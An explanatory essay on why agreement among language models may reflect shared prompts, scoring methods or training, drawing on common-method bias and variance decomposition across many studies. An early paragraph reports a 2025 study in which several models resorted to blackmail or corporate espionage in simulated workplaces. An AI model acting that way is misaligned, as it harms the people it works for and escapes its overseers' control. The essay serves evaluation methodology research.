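# When agreement between language models reflects the prompt

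## What agreement between models is taken to show

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. To learn what models value, how well they reason or where they go wrong, researchers often give the same prompt (the text a model receives) to several models and compare the responses. Cross-model agreement occurs when different models give the same or similar answers, rankings or scores. Researchers commonly read it as evidence about the models themselves, reasoning that a response shared by competing companies' models must come from something deeper than one company's choices.

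In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put models from several providers into simulated workplaces with fictional staff. Some of the models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when they could not reach their goals by acceptable means. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers took the consistency across providers as a sign of "a more fundamental risk from agentic large language models", meaning models that take actions as well as answer questions. The researchers also stressed that the tests limited each model's choices to force certain kinds of action. The consistency is decent evidence that the behavior was not due to one company's training, but much weaker evidence that it was not due to the scenario, because every model faced the same one.

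*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked each of 105 language models eight times to name a tree in one word. Oak made up 95 percent of the answers. This could mean that language models share a preference, a habit or a failure of imagination, but other explanations are also possible.

### Rival explanations

Oak may be the obvious answer. In an earlier psychological study, 31 percent of American students who listed trees put oak first, so the models are following a human tendency and exaggerating it. The comparison is rough because the students could list as many trees as they liked. The point is stronger for questions with a correct answer. Models that all give the capital of France as Paris agree because Paris is the capital. Any claim based on agreement therefore needs a baseline, the amount of agreement expected if the claim were false.

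The prompt may also steer every model the same way. Researchers usually put the question into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap in it, such as "Name a [blank]. Reply with one word only." A system prompt may come first, with instructions about the model's role or rules. In a multiple-choice test, the researcher also chooses the order of the options. Another choice is the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the output. Near zero, the model almost always produces its most probable continuation, and at higher settings less probable ones appear more often. These choices, together with the answer format, any worked examples and the surrounding task, make up the elicitation design, which is everything the researcher fixes to get an answer.

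The prompt can affect both how closely models' answers match people's and how often models agree with each other. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave models items from the World Values Survey in three languages and compared their answers with those of people in five countries. The results changed significantly with the prompting method (an immediate answer or step-by-step reasoning first) and the decoding method (the most probable answer or a sampled one). For *PsychiatryBench* (2025), a set of psychiatric tasks for language models, the researchers tried three prompts and counted how often pairs of models gave matching outputs. The prompt that included worked examples produced the most matches, including 57 out of 66 for Llama and DeepSeek. The researchers preferred that prompt for this reason and called it the most reliable of the three.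 Because the models were the same throughout, the result equally shows that the count depends on the prompt.

The scoring method may also make models seem to agree more than they do. This isn't a problem for the tree question, because a program can check whether two single words match. Longer answers need a measure of similarity, and a common one compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to conclude that different models converge on similar ideas. However, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs expressing different ideas also passed the similarity threshold.

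The other common instrument is a judge, a language model that scores the answers of other models. Counting how often judges agree can mislead researchers because some agreement arises by chance. If two judges each rate nine in ten answers "good" at random, they will still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that on MT-Bench, a widely used test set, kappa was 33 to 41 points below the raw percentage of matching verdicts.

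Finally, the models may agree because their developers trained them in similar ways. Training has two broad stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text, mostly from very large collections of it. In the second, called post-training, developers use example conversations and feedback on the model's answers to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Companies may use overlapping text in the first stage and similar methods in the second, and some train their models on output from other models.

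Researchers disagree, sometimes without noticing, about whether using models from different companies shows that their agreement doesn't come from shared training. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) used three commercial models from different providers as judges and states that this choice ruled out shared training data or architecture as an explanation for any agreement. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that models rating classroom transcripts correlated more strongly with one another than with expert human raters, and gives shared training, on internet text and with the same kind of objective, as the plausible cause. These positions cannot both be right in general. The assumption in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* looks weaker, because a difference in company is poor evidence of a difference in training data. The explanation in *Knowledge without Wisdom* is reasonable,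 though the models there were also given the same transcripts and rating tasks.

Models can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled the kinds of mistakes school students made in mathematics tutoring dialogues. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the labels that human raters had settled on. The majority vote of the three reached a kappa of 0.568 against the human labels, lower than the best single model's 0.597. Voting removes mistakes that models make independently, but these models tended to err in the same direction. The figures don't show whether this tendency came from common training or common instructions. Both can also contribute together, if post-training has taught many models to react to a certain phrasing in the same way.

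### Same answer, same order, same correlation

Papers use "agreement" for at least three different patterns in the data, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In the tree example, the models give the same answer to one question. Models can also agree on how they order several items without giving the same answer about any of them. Suppose one model rates three policies 5, 4 and 3 on a five-point scale and another rates them 3, 2 and 1. Both put the policies in the same order, so their ratings are perfectly correlated. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* collects data suited to this kind of comparison. It presents each model with thousands of pairs of people, companies or countries and builds a ranking from the model's choices. Two models could differ on many individual pairs and still produce similar rankings.

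The reverse gap also exists. Libovický compared models with people and found that a high average match on individual survey answers does not guarantee that the answers are related to each other in the same way. Among people, someone's answer to one question helps predict their answer to another. A model can closely match the human average on both questions without showing that relationship.

A different measure is the correlation between two tests, computed across models. Each model contributes a pair of scores, say one for mathematics and one for programming, and the correlation shows whether models that do well on the first also do well on the second. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models on twelve tests and found a mean correlation of 0.73 between tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports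 a similar pattern for 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard test sets), with a single statistical factor accounting for 75 percent of the variance in scores. The paper presents this as strong evidence for a general capability, but also as a limitation of current testing, in which many benchmarks measure the same thing.

This pattern requires the models to differ, because there would be no correlation to compute if all 591 had the same score in mathematics. A headline such as "models agree" can therefore mean that models are indistinguishable on one question, or that models ranging from very poor to excellent keep roughly the same rank from test to test.

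### Common-method bias

Psychologists met the same difficulty long before language models existed, when they correlated one questionnaire with another. Suppose employees fill in a questionnaire about how supportive their manager is and then, at the same sitting, a second one about how satisfied they are with their work. Both use a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the two scores correlate. Supportive managers may make staff more satisfied, but the scores would correlate to some degree even if management and satisfaction were unrelated. Some employees tick "agree" whatever the statement says, some are in a bad mood that morning, and some remember their earlier answers and want to appear consistent. Each of these pushes a person's two scores in the same direction.

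A trait is the property a researcher wants to measure, such as job satisfaction, and a method is the way of measuring it, such as a self-report on a five-point scale. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the method rather than the trait. Common-method bias is the error in an observed relation that arises because the things compared were measured by the same method. Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003), in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, describe it as a rival explanation for an observed correlation. They trace it to the use of the same respondent, features of the items such as ambiguous wording or a repeated scale, the neighbouring items, and the time, place and medium of measurement. They expect it to be especially strong when all of these coincide, as when employees complete two similar questionnaires in one sitting.

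Their review includes a formula that shows how the bias enters:

observed correlation = r(T) × √(t₁ × t₂) + r(M) × √(m₁ × m₂)

In the first half of the formula, r(T) is the true correlation between the two traits, and t₁ and t₂ are the shares of variance in each measure that come from its trait. In the second half, r(M) is the correlation between the two methods, and m₁ and m₂ are the shares of variance that come from the methods. Cote and Buckley had earlier estimated that, for typical attitude questionnaires, the trait share is 0.298, the method share is 0.407 and the correlation between methods is 0.556. If the two attitudes are actually unrelated, the first half is zero and the second is 0.556 × 0.407, or about 0.23, so the measured correlation comes entirely from the methods. If the attitudes are perfectly correlated, the formula gives only about 0.52, because so little of each score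 reflects the trait. Measurement error can therefore make unrelated attitudes look correlated, as well as obscure a real correlation.

Paul Spector, an organisational psychologist, thinks his field has greatly exaggerated how much a shared method inflates correlations. Spector (2006), in *Method Variance in Organizational Research Truth or Urban Legend?*, rejected the idea that using one method inflates them automatically. His main argument is that if self-report as such had this effect, everything measured by self-report would correlate with everything else. But such studies often contain correlations near zero, as he pointed out in a panel discussion by Brannick, Chan and colleagues (2010), *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?* He accepts that biases exist but attributes them to particular combinations of method and trait. *Method Variance*, a blog post on later work by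 Spector, Gray and Rosen, gives an example. A tendency to see hostile intent in other people's actions affected answers to a questionnaire about conflict at work, but the researchers found no such effect on questionnaires about workload or organisational constraints.

The near-zero correlations do seem to rule out a constant inflation that affects every measure. But as Spector said in the panel discussion, they don't show that any particular pair of measures is free of bias. Researchers still disagree about how large method effects are. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, averaged seven analyses and attributed 41 percent of the variance in measures to traits, 24 percent to methods and 33 percent to random error. Those estimates are based on the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. The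 share due to methods is large, but the review also notes that method variance can inflate a correlation, deflate it or leave it unchanged. The two camps are closer than the phrase "urban legend" suggests, since both now hold that the bias varies from measure to measure.

For a language model, the trait might be a political leaning, a willingness to deceive or an ability to reason, and the method is how researchers elicit and score its answers. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat any shift in a model's answers as method variance if it follows from rewording the prompt or relabeling the answer options without changing the meaning.

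The analogy needs some care. Each employee in the office example answers two questionnaires, and the worry is about how answers to one relate to answers to the other, whereas most studies of cross-model agreement give many models a single questionnaire and compare the models' answers. A wording that pushes every model toward the same word is enough to produce the same answer to a single question. To produce a shared ordering of many questions, the wording has to raise the ratings of some questions more than others, and do so in all the models, because raising every rating by one point would leave the order unchanged. To create a correlation between two tests across models, the method has to suit some models better than others, as when weaker models lose marks on both tests because they fail to follow the answer format.

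Spector's objection also applies here. With Parikh's template, models were nearly unanimous when asked for a tree, but when they were asked for a gemstone, the most common answer, diamond, accounted for only 30 percent of responses. In a smaller rerun with 44 models, asking for "a precious stone" instead raised diamond's share to 88 percent. The template does not produce agreement on every subject, but a small change in wording can still make divided answers nearly unanimous.

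## How a shared prompt makes models agree, and how much it contributes

The gemstone example shows that wording can make models agree, but it does not show how much of an observed agreement comes from wording. Researchers estimate that share by splitting each score into parts and working out which parts two models have in common.

Suppose several models rate their support for each of a hundred policies from 1 to 10, and the prompt tells them all to answer as a cautious government adviser. Each rating is a sum:

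score = overall average + model + prompt + item + model × prompt + model × item + prompt × item + residual

An item is a single question, here about one policy. The model term is high for a model that rates everything generously. The prompt term is high for a prompt that raises every rating from every model. The item term is high for a policy, perhaps funding libraries, that most models support under most prompts.

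The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions, meaning effects that depend on a particular combination. If one model gives nuclear power low ratings whatever the prompt, that is a model-by-item effect. If the word "cautious" lowers every model's rating of nuclear power but doesn't change their ratings of libraries, that is a prompt-by-item effect. This is the main way a shared prompt makes models rank questions alike. A model-by-prompt effect occurs when one model responds more strongly than the others to the role of adviser and lowers all its ratings.

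The residual includes sampling noise, since a model may answer differently when asked again, and any behavior specific to one model on one item under one prompt. Only repeated runs can separate the two, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks that use language models as judges, collected three runs of every combination.

This way of dividing scores comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972. Several researchers now apply it to language models, including Messing (2026) in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Each part is measured by its variance, and if the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores.

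### Three correlations

Now take two lists of a hundred ratings and correlate them across the policies. Anything that is the same for all hundred policies drops out, because adding a constant to a list doesn't change its correlation with another list. The overall average, the model term, the prompt term and the model-by-prompt term all disappear, so the variance within each list is:

total = item + prompt-by-item + model-by-item + residual

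The correlation is the variance that the two lists share, divided by this total. Two models on the same prompt share the item effects and the prompt-by-item effects. One model on two prompts shares the item effects and its own model-by-item effects. Two models on two different prompts share only the item effects. With invented variances of 0.3 for items, 0.4 for prompt-by-item, 0.1 for model-by-item and 0.2 for the residual, the total is 1 and the correlations are easy to read off:

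| Comparison | Correlation across items | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same prompt | (item + prompt-by-item) / total | 0.7 |
| Same model, different prompts | (item + model-by-item) / total | 0.4 |
| Different models, different prompts | item / total | 0.3 |

In this example, a model agrees more with its competitors on the same prompt than with itself on another prompt. The prompt accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7 correlation between models, but a researcher who had only the 0.7 figure might well conclude that the models share firm opinions about policy.

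A study with a single prompt can estimate the correlation of 0.7, but no analysis of its data can separate the item effects from the prompt-by-item effects. The correlation would be the same if item effects contributed all of the 0.7 or if prompt-by-item effects did. Adding models or questions would make the estimate more precise but would not separate the two.

*Machine individuality* (2026) analyses models' ratings of words on 14 scales, including the age at which people learn a word. The analysis has terms for the word, the model, the combination of the two and the residual, and it treats the word term as "shared consensus across models". It has no term for the prompt, so if the instructions shift all the models' ratings of certain words in the same direction, that shift counts as consensus. The omission matters less for the paper's main aim, which is to separate a model's general bias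 from its unusual ratings of particular words, because a shift that all the models share cannot make one model's ratings differ from the others'.

A crossed design, in which every model receives every prompt and every question, gives the other two correlations. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.7 gives the prompt-by-item variance, and subtracting 0.3 from 0.4 gives the model-by-item variance.

A shared prompt can link a model's answers to different questions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. He found none when the model's answers were independent draws. Groups appeared when all the questions in one pass through the test had the same worked examples in the prompt, or the same random seed (the number that fixes the chance element in sampling). This shows that a prompt can help a model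 on some questions and hurt it on others, but because the result concerns one model at a time, it doesn't show whether a prompt affects different models in the same way.

### What is left after changing the prompt

Even the 0.3 includes everything about a question that affects all the models the same way under all the prompts in the study, so it does not isolate something the models have in common.

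The truth is one such thing, as with the capital of France, and the content of the question is another. "Should the government fund libraries?" mentions no cost and so invites a yes, and changing the template doesn't change that wording. The prompts may also be too similar to one another. If every template asks for a letter from A to D, any effect of that answer format is common to all of them and is included in the 0.3.

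Shared training contributes as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, which excludes agreement on correct answers. In results from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with about 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more. That fits an explanation from training, but the questions may also contribute, since some wrong options are more tempting than others.

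The algebra also assumes that one model's peculiarities are independent of another's, which is less accurate when the models are related. In the same paper, two Llama models, one built on a language-only relative of the other, made the same choice in 97 percent of the cases where both were wrong. Such a pair also shares most of its model-by-item effects, so its correlation across different prompts will be higher than the item effects alone would produce.

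### Averaging over more models

Averaging over models cancels out their individual quirks, but an effect that the prompt has on every model stays in the average however many models there are. For a single question, the formula is:

variance of the average = model / M + prompt / P + model-by-prompt / (M × P) + within-model / (M × P × R)

Here M is the number of models, P the number of prompts and R the number of answers each model gives to each prompt. The result measures how much the average would tend to vary if someone repeated the study with newly selected models, prompts and answers. The prompt term is divided only by P.

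Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much models and prompts each contribute to variation in originality in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, a standard exercise in creativity research, with 10 prompts and 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt. An automated system scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5. Differences between models accounted for 40.94 percent of the variance in originality, differences between prompts for 36.43 percent, and the interaction of the two for 12.07 percent. The remaining 10.56 percent came from variation between repeated answers from one model to the same prompt.

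They also counted the ideas in each answer, which creativity researchers call fluency. The prompts explained 4.22 percent of the variance in this count, the models 51.25 percent, and repeated answers 33.70 percent, which leaves about 10.8 percent for the interaction. None of the prompts was designed to change the number of ideas, so their small effect is unsurprising. The models differed widely, with Gemini 3 Pro averaging about 14 ideas per answer and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more than 150.

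Putting these shares into the formula gives the following variances, as percentages of the variance of a single answer. Every design has 100 answers per combination.

| Design | Originality: variance of the average | Part due to the prompt | Fluency: variance of the average | Part due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 prompt | 89.5 | 36.4 | 66.6 | 4.2 |
| 12 models, 1 prompt | 40.9 | 36.4 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
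| 1,000 models, 1 prompt | 36.5 | 36.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 12 models, 10 prompts | 7.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

With 12 models and one prompt, the prompt accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance in the average originality score. Increasing the number of models from 12 to a thousand barely reduces that variance, whereas using ten prompts cuts it by more than four-fifths. Even for fluency, where the prompt's effect looked negligible, the prompt accounts for 45 percent of the variance that remains after averaging over 12 models, because averaging shrinks the other sources of variance.

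The models' agreement also makes the average look more certain than it is. A researcher with one prompt would normally estimate the uncertainty from how much the 12 models differ, but an effect that shifts all the models equally doesn't show up in those differences. For originality, this method gives a variance of about 4.4 when the actual variance is 40.9, so the reported standard error (the usual measure of an average's uncertainty) would be about a third of what it should be.

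Messing demonstrated this kind of overconfidence with data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. He had three language models judge 4,676 of these contests, using five prompts. He then simulated studies that each used one judge and one prompt. The 95 percent confidence intervals from these studies should have contained the average over all the judges and prompts about 95 percent of the time. With 2,000 contests per study, only 78 percent did, because each interval had narrowed around the answer from its own judge and prompt.

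The same logic applies to anything else that a study holds fixed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* derives it for judges who favor some systems over others, and concludes that only adding judges, not items, can reduce the resulting error.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models made Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unfamiliar quantities. If their errors were independent, averaging the estimates would shrink the typical bias by a factor of about 3.9, the square root of 15. Averaging did not shrink it at all (a factor of 1.00). The models' errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that give less weight to extreme quantities. The paper lists similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. A prompt-by-item effect would look the same in these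 data.

### What the 36 percent consists of

The figure for originality depends heavily on which prompts Haase and colleagues chose. One was a plain baseline. Four were minor variations on it, made by changes such as rewording it, reordering the information, adding spelling mistakes or forbidding titles and colons. The other five used recognised prompting strategies. One of these began "You are the most creative person on the planet", and another included an instruction to avoid generic ideas.

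The minor variations scored about the same as the baseline. Originality rose when the prompt assigned a creative persona, suggested different domains to think about or warned against generic ideas. A worked example and an instruction to think step by step made no significant difference. The 36 percent therefore mostly reflects the difference between asking for ideas and asking for unusual ideas, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of a synonym or a misplaced comma.

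Whether such a strong change still counts as part of the method is debatable. Messing would compare only prompts that measure the same thing, with the same task, answer format and level of reasoning. By that standard, asking a model to be "the most creative person" might be a different test. But the right range of prompts depends on the claim. A prompt that makes most language models more original is evidence against the unqualified claim that they are unoriginal. If the claim is only about how models respond to a plain request, near-paraphrases of that request are the fairer comparison.

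The persona prompt also affected some models more than others, tripling the variance between models from 0.037 to 0.112. Grok 4.1 ranked first under this prompt and as low as eleventh under others, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second under every prompt. A strong prompt can therefore raise scores across a group of models while making the models less alike.

Forbidding colons, by contrast, reduced variety. The models followed the instruction almost perfectly, and many of them had to abandon their usual layout of a title followed by a colon. They converged on identical phrasings, with more than 100 exact copies of some common ideas. The share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points, although average originality did not fall. The variance of originality scores did not reveal this convergence, but a count of matching answers would have.

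The estimate is also less precise than it looks. Haase and colleagues report a 95 percent interval of 35.8 to 37.1 percent for the prompt's share, but they obtained it by resampling answers within each combination of model and prompt. This accounts for noise in the answers but not for the uncertainty from using only ten prompts. Even under ideal conditions, the 95 percent interval for a variance estimated from ten random draws runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it. The study also used only one object, the plastic bottle, so its data cannot be used to distinguish a prompt's effect on all objects from its effect on plastic bottles in particular, or to calculate the three correlations.

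### Other estimates of the prompt's share

Specification-curve analysis, which social scientists developed for statistical work, is another way to study choices of prompt. The researcher lists all the defensible ways to carry out a study, runs them all and sorts the results by size to show how far a conclusion depends on arbitrary choices. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used the idea to display 4,392 analyses that AI agents had run on one survey dataset about immigration and support for welfare. Some found a positive effect and some a negative one, and no single choice fully separated the two groups.

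The method can also be applied to prompts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applied it to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number. Across 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other choices, the measured effect ranged from below zero to larger than is typical in people. A researcher could therefore report strong human-like anchoring or none by selecting a reasonable-looking subset of those combinations.

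In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh measured how much the prompt, the model and other settings affect the responses of language models that stand in for survey respondents. Their full grid had 2,592 cells, covering six models and choices such as persona, question framing, temperature and number of worked examples. They ran 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. On gun control, the framing explained 16 percent of the variance in responses and the model explained 6.5 percent. On the other two questions, the model mattered most.

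The broad partisan pattern nevertheless held up. The simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95 percent of specifications on two of the questions and 83 percent on the third, although on the well-posed questions the gap between them was 1.7 to 2.2 times the gap among real voters. This consistency in direction is very strong evidence that agreement on a direction does not depend on one prompt, even though in the same study the prompt explained more than the model did on gun control.

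In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models ten questions from an international values survey. They placed the answers on a map of the world's cultures, with one axis running from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. They ran one prompt with ten random seeds, and separately tried 30 system prompts that combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent.

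For each model and question, the researchers added the standard deviation across seeds to the standard deviation across prompts and divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 percent. Noise may still have contributed less variance than the models did in those cases. For example, if the seeds and the prompts each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the models have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is exactly 1, but the variance is 0.5 from noise and 1 from the models. The researchers chose to add standard deviations as a conservative upper bound.

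The ratio indicates whether a study can tell one model from another. For claims about what the models have in common, the effect of tone on their average is more useful. Both the friendly and the combative prompts moved the average toward self-expression and secular values, and the combative one raised the secular score by 0.51 map units. The shift varied widely between models. Mistral-7B moved by as much as 2.41 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, while one of the Qwen models hardly moved at all.

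Under neutral prompts, all ten models that answered enough questions to appear on the map landed in its self-expressive half, including those developed in China. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute this less to training data than to the survey as researchers have given it to models, with ten questions in English. Their results don't fully support this view. The prompts shifted the models as a group but did not spread them apart, and the experiment never varied the language or replaced the questions, so either the training data or the survey could still explain the agreement.

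Some studies measure how often changing the prompt turns a right answer into a wrong one. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from standard tests without changing their meaning, by paraphrasing them or adding typing errors, spaces, quotation marks and personas. They then divided the variance in each model's correctness into a share due to the question and a share due to the alteration, called the prompt share here. If a model averages 50 percent, its prompt share is zero when it always gets the same half of the questions right, and 100 percent when it gets every question right under half of the alterations and every question wrong under the rest.

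The prompt's share was about half for most open-weight models (those that anyone can download) and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so the share includes some sampling noise, and they describe it as an upper bound. They also calculated it separately for each model, so it would be the same whether a typing error made every model miss the same question, which increases agreement, or made each model miss a different one, which reduces it. A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 percent of comparisons, so at least some effects were specific to particular models.

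*Knowledge without Wisdom* comes closest to the full breakdown, since it crossed 16 models with several prompting strategies, seven rating tasks and a set of classroom transcripts. It divided up the squared difference between a model's rating of a lesson and a measure of how much the teacher's students learned. The prompt alone accounted for only 2 percent of this error. Prompt effects that were specific to certain tasks or transcripts but common to all models accounted for between 0 and 2 percent each, while prompt effects that depended on both the model and the transcript accounted for 14 percent.

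In this case, changing the prompt mostly moved the models in different directions. This strengthens the paper's interpretation that its models' shared errors came from something other than the prompt, but the estimate is very imprecise, as expected with only a few prompts. The 95 percent interval for the prompt's own share runs from 0 to 58 percent.

Messing also found that the prompt accounted for little of the variance. On 141 responses from a safety test, the wording of the judges' prompt accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance in the average rating, while the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all the terms involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance, and accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 percent across four versions of the prompt.

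### Why the shares differ so much

These estimates of the prompt's share range from almost nothing to about half. They do not contradict one another, because the share depends on everything else in the study. How much the prompts differed is probably the largest factor. Messing's four prompt versions on MMLU all asked for the same thing in the same format, whereas the bottle prompts included direct encouragement to be original.

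The task also limits how much a prompt can change the answers. Most models answer easy test questions correctly, and rewording the questions is unlikely to change their answers. In Messing's safety test, about 94 percent of the ratings were "safe", which left few borderline cases for the wording to affect. An open request for ideas has no single correct answer, so the prompt has more room to influence the responses. Even then, a prompt tends to affect the quality it mentions, as the contrast between originality and fluency shows.

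The choice of models also changes the result. Adding very weak models to a group of strong ones raises the variance between models and lowers the prompt's share, even though the prompt's effect is unchanged. Noise in the models' answers lowers the share too. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) used two models, GPT and Llama, to invent economic crises. For one of the simulated shocks, the prompt's share was 95 percent with GPT and 41 percent with Llama. The paper warns, when discussing a related measure, that Llama's answers varied four to seven times as much as GPT's under similar prompts. That variation would lower the prompt's share for Llama even if the prompt moved both models by the same amount.

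The prompt's share of the variance also depends on how much the rated items differ. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on a range of qualities. Differences between the texts accounted for 34.4 percent of the variance on average, but only 13 percent for integrity and 4 percent for a measure of how specific the language was. The rest came from differences between the models or from how particular models treated particular texts. An estimate of the prompt's share from one quality or task is therefore a weak guide to its share in another. The bottle study had no differences between items, and including some would have lowered the prompt's percentage.

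### A share of variance is not a share of agreement

The parts of a score affect agreement between models in different ways, so Haase and colleagues' result does not mean that 36 percent of that agreement comes from the prompt.

In the invented example, the four variances that affect correlations across items added up to 1. Suppose the model's general effect has a variance of 0.6 and the prompt's general effect a variance of 0.4, so the total variance of scores is 2. The prompt's general effect and the prompt-by-item effect then each account for 20 percent of the total variance. The prompt-by-item effect contributes 57 percent of the 0.7 correlation between models on the same prompt, but the prompt's general effect contributes nothing because it shifts every item's score by the same amount. A model-by-prompt effect would also count toward the prompt's influence on scores, and it would make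 the models' average ratings differ.

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several tests and measured the logit of the correct answer. A logit is the raw score that a model computes for a possible next piece of text before turning the scores into probabilities. In nearly all of the models, the template explained more of the variance in logits than the question did. The models were small and mostly old, with at most four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Large effects on logits need not produce any agreement in answers, because a template can raise the logits of all four options together and leave the model's choice unchanged.

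The general prompt effect matters when agreement means giving the same answer. If a prompt pushes all ratings toward the top of a ten-point scale, more models will answer 10 and match exactly. In the study by Nguyen and Ahmad, several models gave the maximum rating every time when asked how justifiable homosexuality is. The question therefore looked reliable across the group, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its initial answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts.

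When nearly every model answers "oak", the answers to that prompt vary too little for a breakdown of variance to be informative. The prompt could be responsible for all of the agreement or none of it, and finding out requires answers to other prompts. The three correlations, or the corresponding rates of matching answers, are therefore more useful for judging the prompt's contribution than any percentage of variance.

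### Whether rigid scoring exaggerates the effect

Some of the apparent effect of prompts may come from how researchers mark the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the evidence for prompt sensitivity arises this way. A marking program that checks for "B" may reject "the second option", or a correct answer in different words. If one template elicits the form the program accepts and another doesn't, measured accuracy will change even though both answers are correct.

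They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the answers first with conventional rules and then with a language model as judge, which checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the options instead of using its written answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates under the conventional method and half a point with the judge.

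Rankings also became steadier. For the same four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. The improvement was smaller on two other multiple-choice tests, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The paper also gives higher figures that include three commercial models. Part of the difference may reflect a wider range of ability, since rankings change less when some models are much better than others.

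Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of answers. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. They conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which seems too strong, because on GPQA Diamond the figure was only 52 percent. Nearly half of those questions changed between right and wrong at least once. The models always output their most probable continuation, so sampling noise can explain little of this. Rigid scoring clearly made the templates' effect look larger than it was, but the templates did change whether some answers were right.

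Messing's MMLU analysis happens to show how large the inflation can be. He left out a fifth version of the prompt, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because he required a constant answer format. Many responses to that version ran too long and were incomplete. Had he included it and counted the incomplete responses as wrong, the prompt's share would have risen from 2.7 to 70 percent.

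The objection applies most to Brittlebench's estimates. Its multiple-choice prompts asked for a letter, so a change that disturbed the format of the answer could be scored as a loss of ability. The two studies agree on paraphrases, however. In Brittlebench, paraphrases lowered scores by about one percentage point or less in every model except GPT-5, which dropped 5.7 points, while typing errors and similar changes to words lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points. Hua and colleagues did not test typing errors, so their results neither support nor contradict that finding.

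Values surveys have no correct answers, but a program still has to extract a number from each response. Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o was much less stable than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They suggest, without direct evidence, that GPT-4o may have hedged or rephrased its answers in ways their program misread. If so, some of the prompt effect they measured also came from scoring errors.

In the bottle task, longer ideas tended to receive higher automated originality scores, with a correlation of 0.35, so a prompt that encourages elaborate descriptions could raise the scores without making the ideas more original. Haase and colleagues adjusted for length and found that the ranking of the models largely held. This gives some reassurance about the models' contribution to the scores, but the prompt's contribution remains uncertain.

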